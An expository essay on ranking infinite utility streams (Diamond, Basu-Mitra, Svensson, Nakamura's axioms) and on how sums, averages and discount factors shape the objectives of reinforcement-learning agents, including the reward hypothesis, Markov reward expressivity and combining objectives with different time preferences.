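The discounted sum violates finite anonymity, the limit average violates strong Pareto, and overtaking isn't complete. Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no ranking satisfies all four conditions. Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel later showed that the conflict remains even if we weaken strong Pareto to require only that improving every moment improves the trajectory.

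Lauwers considers continuity a rather technical condition, because it depends on how we measure the distance between trajectories. In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped it and asked only for a function that gives better trajectories higher numbers. They showed that no such function can satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity.

The proof shows that assigning a value to every trajectory would require more non-overlapping gaps between values than the number line can hold. List the rational numbers between 0 and 1 as r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. For each real number p between 0 and 1, let A(p) be the trajectory with a utility of 1 at step n if rₙ is below p, and 0 otherwise. Let B(p) be the same trajectory with one of its zeros raised to 1. By strong Pareto, B(p) is better than A(p), so there is a gap between their values.

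Now take a number q larger than p. A(q) has a 1 wherever A(p) does, and infinitely many more, because there are infinitely many rational numbers between p and q. B(p) has only one more 1 than A(p). If A(q) also has a 1 at that step, A(q) is better than B(p) by strong Pareto. If it doesn't, we can move the extra 1 in B(p) to a step where A(q) has a 1 and A(p) has a 0. By finite anonymity, the move doesn't change how good B(p) is, so A(q) is again better than B(p).

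The gap for q is therefore entirely above the gap for p, so every real number between 0 and 1 has its own separate gap. Each gap contains a different rational number. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are rational numbers, so the function can't exist.

A ranking without numbers can still satisfy the conditions. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete, transitive rankings satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. We can start with an incomplete ranking that places one trajectory above another whenever reordering finitely many of the first trajectory's moments makes it better than the second at some step and worse at none. By a general theorem, we can extend this ranking to cover every pair. The theorem relies on the axiom of choice, by which we can select one member from each set in any collection, even without a rule for selecting them.

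Zame and Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, proved that some such axiom is unavoidable. Zame showed that any such ranking would yield a set too irregular to have a well-defined size, and Lauwers derived another kind of irregular set, even when 0 and 1 are the only utilities. Proving in standard set theory that these sets exist requires a strong form of the axiom of choice. So the rankings exist if we accept the axiom, but nobody can write one down and use it.

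Trajectory u is ahead after every odd step, and v is ahead after every even step. A complete ranking could compare them by treating either the odd steps or the even steps as decisive. To rank every pair of trajectories this way, we would have to make such a choice for every division of the steps into two sets, and the choices would have to be consistent with one another. Mathematicians call a suitable collection of decisive sets a free ultrafilter, and no explicit example is possible. The usual construction of the hyperreal numbers also depends on a free ultrafilter, so hyperreal sums don't avoid the problem.

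Zame also claimed that any ranking with finite anonymity must leave almost all pairs of trajectories without a strict winner. *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (Greinecker and Nielsen, 2025) disproves this by adapting Svensson's argument to produce a ranking in which almost every pair has a strict winner. The error doesn't affect Zame's other theorems, so this ranking has no explicit description either.

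The theorems apply to rankings of all endless trajectories, including very irregular ones. For trajectories that eventually repeat themselves, we can compare a first and use b to break ties. This ranking is explicit and complete, and it satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity. It isn't continuous, and it needs two numbers for each trajectory, like the two-column rule for higher and lower goods. No finite benefit can make up for a lower long-run average, however small the difference.

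### Axioms for the long-run average

Someone who wants a single number and equal treatment of times has to weaken strong Pareto. Recent work shows which conditions then lead to the limit average, also called the Cesàro average. *A characterization of Cesàro average utility* (Pivato, 2022) establishes when a preference over endless sequences of outcomes amounts to giving each outcome a utility and preferring the sequence with the higher limit average. According to Nakamura, the key condition is separability, as it is for the finite sum. *A simple and general axiomatization of average utility maximization for infinite streams* (Li and Wakker, 2024) derives the same formula with almost no restriction on which sequences the preference covers, as long as they include all periodic ones, such as a life that repeats the same week for ever.

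Nakamura works directly with utilities and uses five conditions, with a weak form of additivity in place of separability. Two of the conditions are finite anonymity and continuity. The other three are:

- **Uniform Pareto.** If one trajectory is better than another by at least some fixed amount at every moment, it is better overall.
- **One-moment additivity.** Adding the same amount to the same moment of two trajectories doesn't change their ranking.
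- **Mean consistency.** Cut two trajectories off after T steps and let each continue for ever at its own average so far. If the first is at least as good as the second in this form for every large enough T, it is at least as good overall.

For trajectories that have a limit average, these five conditions hold if and only if trajectories are ranked by their limit averages. Finite anonymity and one-moment additivity together imply that moving utility from one moment to another makes no difference to the ranking. We can therefore redistribute utility freely among the first T moments as long as the total stays the same. If each trajectory then continues at its average so far, the one with the higher average is better by uniform Pareto. Mean consistency extends this result to the original trajectories, and continuity handles ties.

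Mean consistency seems to assume the conclusion, because it uses averages to fill in the future. Nakamura admits that using averages this way is open to criticism but points out that very different rules also satisfy the condition, including ranking trajectories by the greatest lower bound of their utilities.

Nakamura also considers all bounded trajectories, including those without a limit average. The five conditions then allow more than one ranking, but each ranking must agree with the limit average wherever it exists and cannot contradict catching up. The trajectory with doubling blocks must get a value between 1/3 and 2/3, but the conditions don't determine which. The lower limit of the average satisfies all five conditions, so there is an explicit and complete ranking of bounded trajectories if we give up strong Pareto.

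If we keep continuity, we have to give up strong Pareto. Take the trajectory (1, 0, 0, 0, …). Since moving utility between moments makes no difference, we can spread the 1 evenly over the first thousand steps, at 0.001 each. The result is no better than 0.001 at every step for ever. Spreading the 1 over more steps shows that the original trajectory is no better than any smaller positive constant for ever. By continuity, it is then no better than 0 for ever, so a single good moment adds nothing. By the same reasoning, a million years of agony would make an endless life no worse. This is a good reason to give up continuity instead, and to let finite differences break ties between equal averages.

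## Sums, averages and discounts as objectives for artificial agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. The designer decides what earns reward and whether to sum, average or discount the rewards, and these decisions affect what the agent learns to do.

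The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that pursuing any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says that whether this is true depends on what we mean by "goals and purposes".

The reward hypothesis is trivially true on some readings. If the goal is a particular policy, the designer can give +1 for every action that follows it and −1 for every other action, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. But then the designer must already know the right action in every state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes another trivial version, in which the reward for each step is the change it makes to the value of the whole history, uₜ = V(hₜ) − V(hₜ₋₁).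 This redefinition can turn any evaluation of a life into a sum, but computing the reward may require a complete memory of the past. The hypothesis is more interesting if the reward has to be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the latest step.

### From preferences to rewards

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh ask which preferences a Markov reward can express. They consider preferences over trajectories and over lotteries, which assign probabilities to trajectories. They begin with the four axioms of expected utility theory: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence requires that if lottery L is better than M, a coin toss between L and N is better than the same toss between M and N. Continuity requires that if L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.

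These axioms guarantee a utility function u whose expected value ranks all lotteries, but they don't determine how the utility of a trajectory depends on its steps. To address this, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add memorylessness, the assumption that which of two futures is better does not depend on how the agent reached its present state.

Let t be a transition, a single move from one state to the next, and let τ be a trajectory that could follow it. By memorylessness, the possible futures rank the same way whether we score them alone, by u(τ), or with t in front, by u(t·τ). Two expected-utility functions that agree on every lottery can differ only in their zero and their unit. So

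u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ)

If the empty trajectory has utility 0, then the reward r(t) is the utility of the transition t alone. The positive number m(t) multiplies the utility of everything that comes after t. Three transitions in a row have utility r(t₁) + m(t₁)r(t₂) + m(t₁)m(t₂)r(t₃). This is the discounted sum if m is the same number γ for every transition, and the plain sum if m is always 1.

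Memorylessness is only half of the separability of times, because which of two pasts is better may still depend on the future. Suppose one opening has a reward of 3 and a multiplier of 0.5, and another has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 1. The first opening followed by a future worth 10 gives a total of 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8. The second followed by a future worth 8 gives 2 + 1 × 8 = 10. The second trajectory is better, although each of its parts is worse on its own.

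The plain sum requires a stronger axiom, additivity, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh admit is hard to interpret. Suppose one coin toss gives t followed by τ on heads and nothing on tails, while another gives t alone on heads and τ alone on tails. Additivity implies that the two tosses are equally good. Their expected utilities are half of r(t) + m(t)u(τ) and half of r(t) + u(τ), so m(t) must be 1 unless u(τ) is 0. Someone who thinks that t and τ are worth more together than apart will reject the axiom.

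Bowling and colleagues derive the same formula from an axiom they call temporal γ-indifference, which says that putting a transition t in front of two histories multiplies the difference between their values by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1. They prove that, given the expected-utility axioms, this is equivalent to memorylessness, except that memorylessness does not limit γ(t) to at most 1. The preferences then determine the kind of objective. A constant γ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, a γ of 1 everywhere gives a total or a long-run average, and a γ of 0 can mark the point where one episode, such as a game, ends and another begins. For runs that never end, they apply the catching-up criterion to expected totals.

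### Goals that no Markov reward fits

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the reward hypothesis excludes incomparable or incommensurable goals. For example, someone who ranks higher goods above any amount of lower ones violates continuity. They prefer any chance of the higher good, however small, to the lower good, so no gamble between the higher good and nothing is exactly as good to them as the lower one.

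Bowling and colleagues show that constraints can violate independence. Suppose a robot should deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping its expected energy use within a budget. Plan A delivers 10 parcels and uses exactly the budget, while plan B delivers 20 but goes 5 units over, so A is better. Plan C delivers nothing and stays 5 units under. A coin toss between A and C delivers 5 parcels on average. A coin toss between B and C delivers 10 and meets the budget on average, so it is better than the toss between A and C, even though A is better than B.

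A dislike of risk can violate memorylessness. In another example from the same paper, the agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the designer penalises variation in the total heavily enough, the best policy is to choose whichever reward brings the total to 1. The best choice therefore depends on a reward the agent has already received.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward, even in simple environments. One kind requires an agent to behave differently in two places. For example, an agent might alternate between two rooms whatever it does, pressing a red or a green button in each. We want it to press red in one room and green in the other, but we don't mind which way round. Under a Markov reward, a policy's value is one amount for its choice in the first room plus another for its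 choice in the second. The values of red–green and green–red therefore add up to the same total as those of red–red and green–green, so the two policies we want can't both be better than the two we don't.

The agent could solve this task if its state included the last button it pressed. Adding the earlier reward to the state also solves the problem about risk. Expanding the state is a useful way to save the hypothesis when a little memory is enough. But the more of the past we include, the closer we come to the trivial version of it, in which the reward can depend on everything.

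### Whether the discount factor should be constant

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, also derives a reward and a multiplier for each step, and argues that a constant discount factor can't represent all rational preferences. In his example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and can jump down to a lower path but not climb back up. He sets the value of staying on the low path at 100, the middle path at 0 and the high path at 50, and also gives values for several routes that change paths. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the rewards that fit those routes and the high path would make the low path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. He proves that no other constant γ below 1 works either.

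Pitis even allows a multiplier above 1 at some steps, provided there is discounting in the long run. Earlier theorists had ruled this out by imagining the same step repeated without limit. If the multiplier were 2, each repetition of the step before a benefit would double the benefit's value. Pitis replies that some steps can't be repeated, as when a chess player can't keep making the same opening pawn move.

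A designer who wants a constant γ can still have one, in a sense. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, some reward function makes the best policy the same as the one the original preferences recommend. The reward for an action is

(best value achievable after the action) − γ × (best value expected from the next state)

To calculate it, the designer must already know how good the best policy is. The resulting rewards may also rank inferior policies wrongly, as they do on the cliff, which is a serious limitation because a trained agent may never find the best policy.

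### When adding a constant changes behaviour

Under Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's theorem, we can multiply all rewards by the same positive number but cannot add a constant to them. The empty trajectory is worth 0, so a reward of 0 marks the neutral level.

Suppose an agent maximizes its total reward and can end its run at any time. If it receives +1 per step, a run of n steps totals n, so the agent prolongs the run as far as possible. Subtracting 2 from every reward changes the total to −n, so the agent ends the run at once.

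A designer might subtract 1 from an agent's reward at every step to make it hurry. Suppose the exit of a maze is 30 steps away and gives a reward of 20, while a pit one step away ends the run with a penalty of 5. Reaching the exit totals −10 and falling into the pit totals −6, so the agent heads for the pit. If we add 1 to the reward for every step, the totals become 20 for the exit and −5 for the pit, so the agent heads for the exit.

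A positive reward per step can have the opposite effect. Suppose finishing a task gives a reward of 5 and ends the run, while each step of waiting gives 1. With γ at 0.9, waiting forever earns a discounted total of 10, so the agent never finishes. In general, if waiting gives c per step and finishing gives B, the agent waits whenever c is greater than (1 − γ)B.

Pitis represents a finished run by a final state that repeats for ever, much as Adler treats "dead" as a state with its own number. Adding a constant to the reward in every state, including this one, doesn't change how runs rank by discounted sum or by limit average. But the limit average can't distinguish between runs that end in the same final state, because they all have the same average. Averaging only over the steps before the end would bring back Hurka's problem, because the agent would end its run to avoid a good step that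 was below its average.

### Fixed lifetimes and sliding horizons

Another way to keep totals finite is to ignore rewards after a certain point. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) give their agents a fixed lifetime and add up the rewards until it ends. They note that a fixed lifetime is time consistent, unlike a sliding horizon, which always extends the same number of steps ahead.

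An example adapted from *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) shows the difference. An agent can collect a single reward, worth (k − 1)/k at step k, so the reward grows the longer the agent waits, as in the problem of endless waiting.

With a fixed lifetime of ten steps, the agent plans to collect 0.9 at step 10 and does so. If it instead counts only the present step and the next one, it plans at step 1 to collect 1/2 at step 2. But at step 2 it also counts step 3, so it postpones collecting to get 2/3. It does the same at every later step and never collects anything.

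The sliding horizon gives full weight to every reward up to its edge and none beyond it, so the weights don't fall at a constant rate, and the agent can reverse its plans. A fixed lifetime attaches the weights to dates instead, but designers often don't know the lifetime in advance because, as Hutter says, how long people run a system often depends on how well it performs. An agent with a fixed lifetime also has no reason to avoid damage that would appear only after its last step. Chess programs often use a sliding horizon and roughly estimate the value of the position at its edge. Hutter accepts that this can work in practice, even though it can produce inconsistent plans.

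Exponential discounting avoids the inconsistency but still limits how far ahead an agent looks. With γ at 0.95, the next 14 steps carry about half the total weight, however long the agent has been running. Hutter objects that for any effective horizon, some task needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

He recommends weights that fall roughly as the inverse square of the date, such as 1/(k(k + 1)) for step k. The weight remaining from step k onwards is then 1/k, and half of it lies in the next k steps, so the agent in effect looks 20 steps ahead at step 20 and 1,000 steps ahead at step 1,000. Its plans remain consistent because each weight is attached to a fixed date. The designer doesn't have to choose a time scale in advance, but still has to choose when to start counting. Resetting the count would make the agent short-sighted again, even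 if nothing in its environment had changed.

### Discounting or averaging in continuing tasks

Some tasks, such as routing internet traffic or controlling the temperature of a data centre, have no natural end. Naik, Shariff, Sutton and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that designers should maximise average reward in such tasks.

Their argument starts from the usual definition of the best discounted policy, which is the one with the highest discounted value in every state. Such a policy exists if an agent can store a separate action for each state. In large environments, agents instead use function approximation, in which a compact formula such as a neural network covers many states at once and can't represent every policy. If it can't represent the best policy, there may be no policy among the rest that does best in every state.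 For example, one policy might be worth 10 in one state and 4 in another, while a second is worth 8 and 7.

To choose between them, the designer has to decide how much each state matters. Naik and colleagues reject giving all the weight to the starting state, because a long-running agent may never return to it. They consider it more meaningful to weight each state by how often the agent visits it in the long run. But then the discount factor no longer affects the ranking. If the agent's current state follows these long-run frequencies, so does its state at every later step, and its expected reward is always the long-run average r̄. The discounted value is

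r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1 − γ)

The policy with the highest average is therefore best for any γ.

Common learning methods choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state rather than maximising this weighted value, so γ does affect what they do. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that repeatedly chooses between a small immediate reward and a larger delayed one. Suppose both options take five steps, and one gives a reward of 1 on the first step while the other gives 2 on the fifth. The second has twice the average reward per step, 0.4 against 0.2, but a discounting agent takes it only if 2γ⁴ > 1, which requires γ above about 0.84.

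Raising γ far enough would solve this, as it does under Blackwell's criterion. But Naik and colleagues point out that how high γ must be depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the designer usually doesn't know. Most methods for learning discounted values also become less stable as γ approaches 1. Methods that learn average reward directly don't need a γ, and researchers have been developing them since at least 1993.

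Hutter proves that the average reward and the discounted value of the remaining rewards approach the same limit as time passes, provided both limits exist. The result holds for any discount weights that never increase and have a finite total, if the remaining weights are rescaled at each step to add up to 1. Either limit may fail to exist, however. If the rewards alternate between 1 and 0, the average approaches 0.5, but with γ at 0.9 the discounted value keeps switching between about 0.53 and 0.47.

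The theorem concerns how to score a given stream. It doesn't settle which objective a designer should use, because agents trained on the two objectives may produce different streams, as the choice between two routes shows. Naik and colleagues make a good case that γ is more than a technical convenience, but their case for averages is weaker where mistakes are permanent. They define average reward under conditions in which the agent's long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it starts. Hutter notes that the real world isn't like this, since losing an arm is irreversible. Even when a system can fully recover, the long-run average ignores any finite loss, such as a data centre overheating for its first year.

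### Combining objectives with different discount factors

An agent may have to serve several people, or pursue several goals, with different discount factors. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that adding their discounted values can make the agent procrastinate forever. In the paper's example, the agent chooses at each step between playing, for a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and working, for a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9.

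| Plan | Combined value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever. But if the agent reevaluates its options at the next step, the same plan is best again, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose that each objective and their combination satisfy the expected-utility axioms and are time consistent. Suppose also that two plans are equally good under the combination whenever they are equally good under every objective. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values, up to a constant.

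Suppose that, as seen from tomorrow, two futures are equally good for objective 1 but differ by d for objective 2. If objective 2 has weight w₂ and discount factor γ₂, the futures differ in combined value by w₂d tomorrow and by w₂γ₂d today, so the combination must discount by γ₂. Swapping the objectives shows that it must also discount by γ₁. Both can hold only if the two discount factors are equal.

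Pitis solves this problem by multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after each step. In the example, both weights start at 1, and after one step play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Another step of play is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while a step of work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works as planned. The combined reward for an action depends on what has happened before, even though each separate reward doesn't. The agent needs to remember only one extra number for each objective.

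This restores consistency, but the more patient objective gradually dominates. Suppose a household robot serves Alice, whose discount factor is 0.9, and Bob, whose factor is 0.99. If they start with equal weights, Alice's weight is less than 1% of Bob's after 50 steps. She may have accepted this at the start, when she cared little about step 50, but she will care about it a great deal when it arrives. Pitis likewise warns that full consistency means preferences at the first step determine everything that follows.

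Pitis also rejects weighting states by how often the agent visits them, which would treat all steps alike. Among policies that never change, this weighting selects always working, which is worth 3.00, even though playing once at the start would raise the value to 3.20 and, he argues, hurt nobody.

His compromise is to let the influence of past weights fade. At each step, the agent mixes its accumulated weights with the current generation's initial weights, and a number η between 0 and 1 sets the share of the accumulated ones. He tests this on a version of the example in which the agent's preference changes over ten steps from constant play to playing once every ten steps. With η at 1, the agent plays once and then works for ever. This plan is worth 3.200 by the first step's preferences but doesn't reflect the new preference. With η at 0.98, the agent plays once, works for 50 steps and then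 plays every tenth step. This plan takes later preferences into account and is worth 3.198 by the first step's preferences, only 0.002 less.
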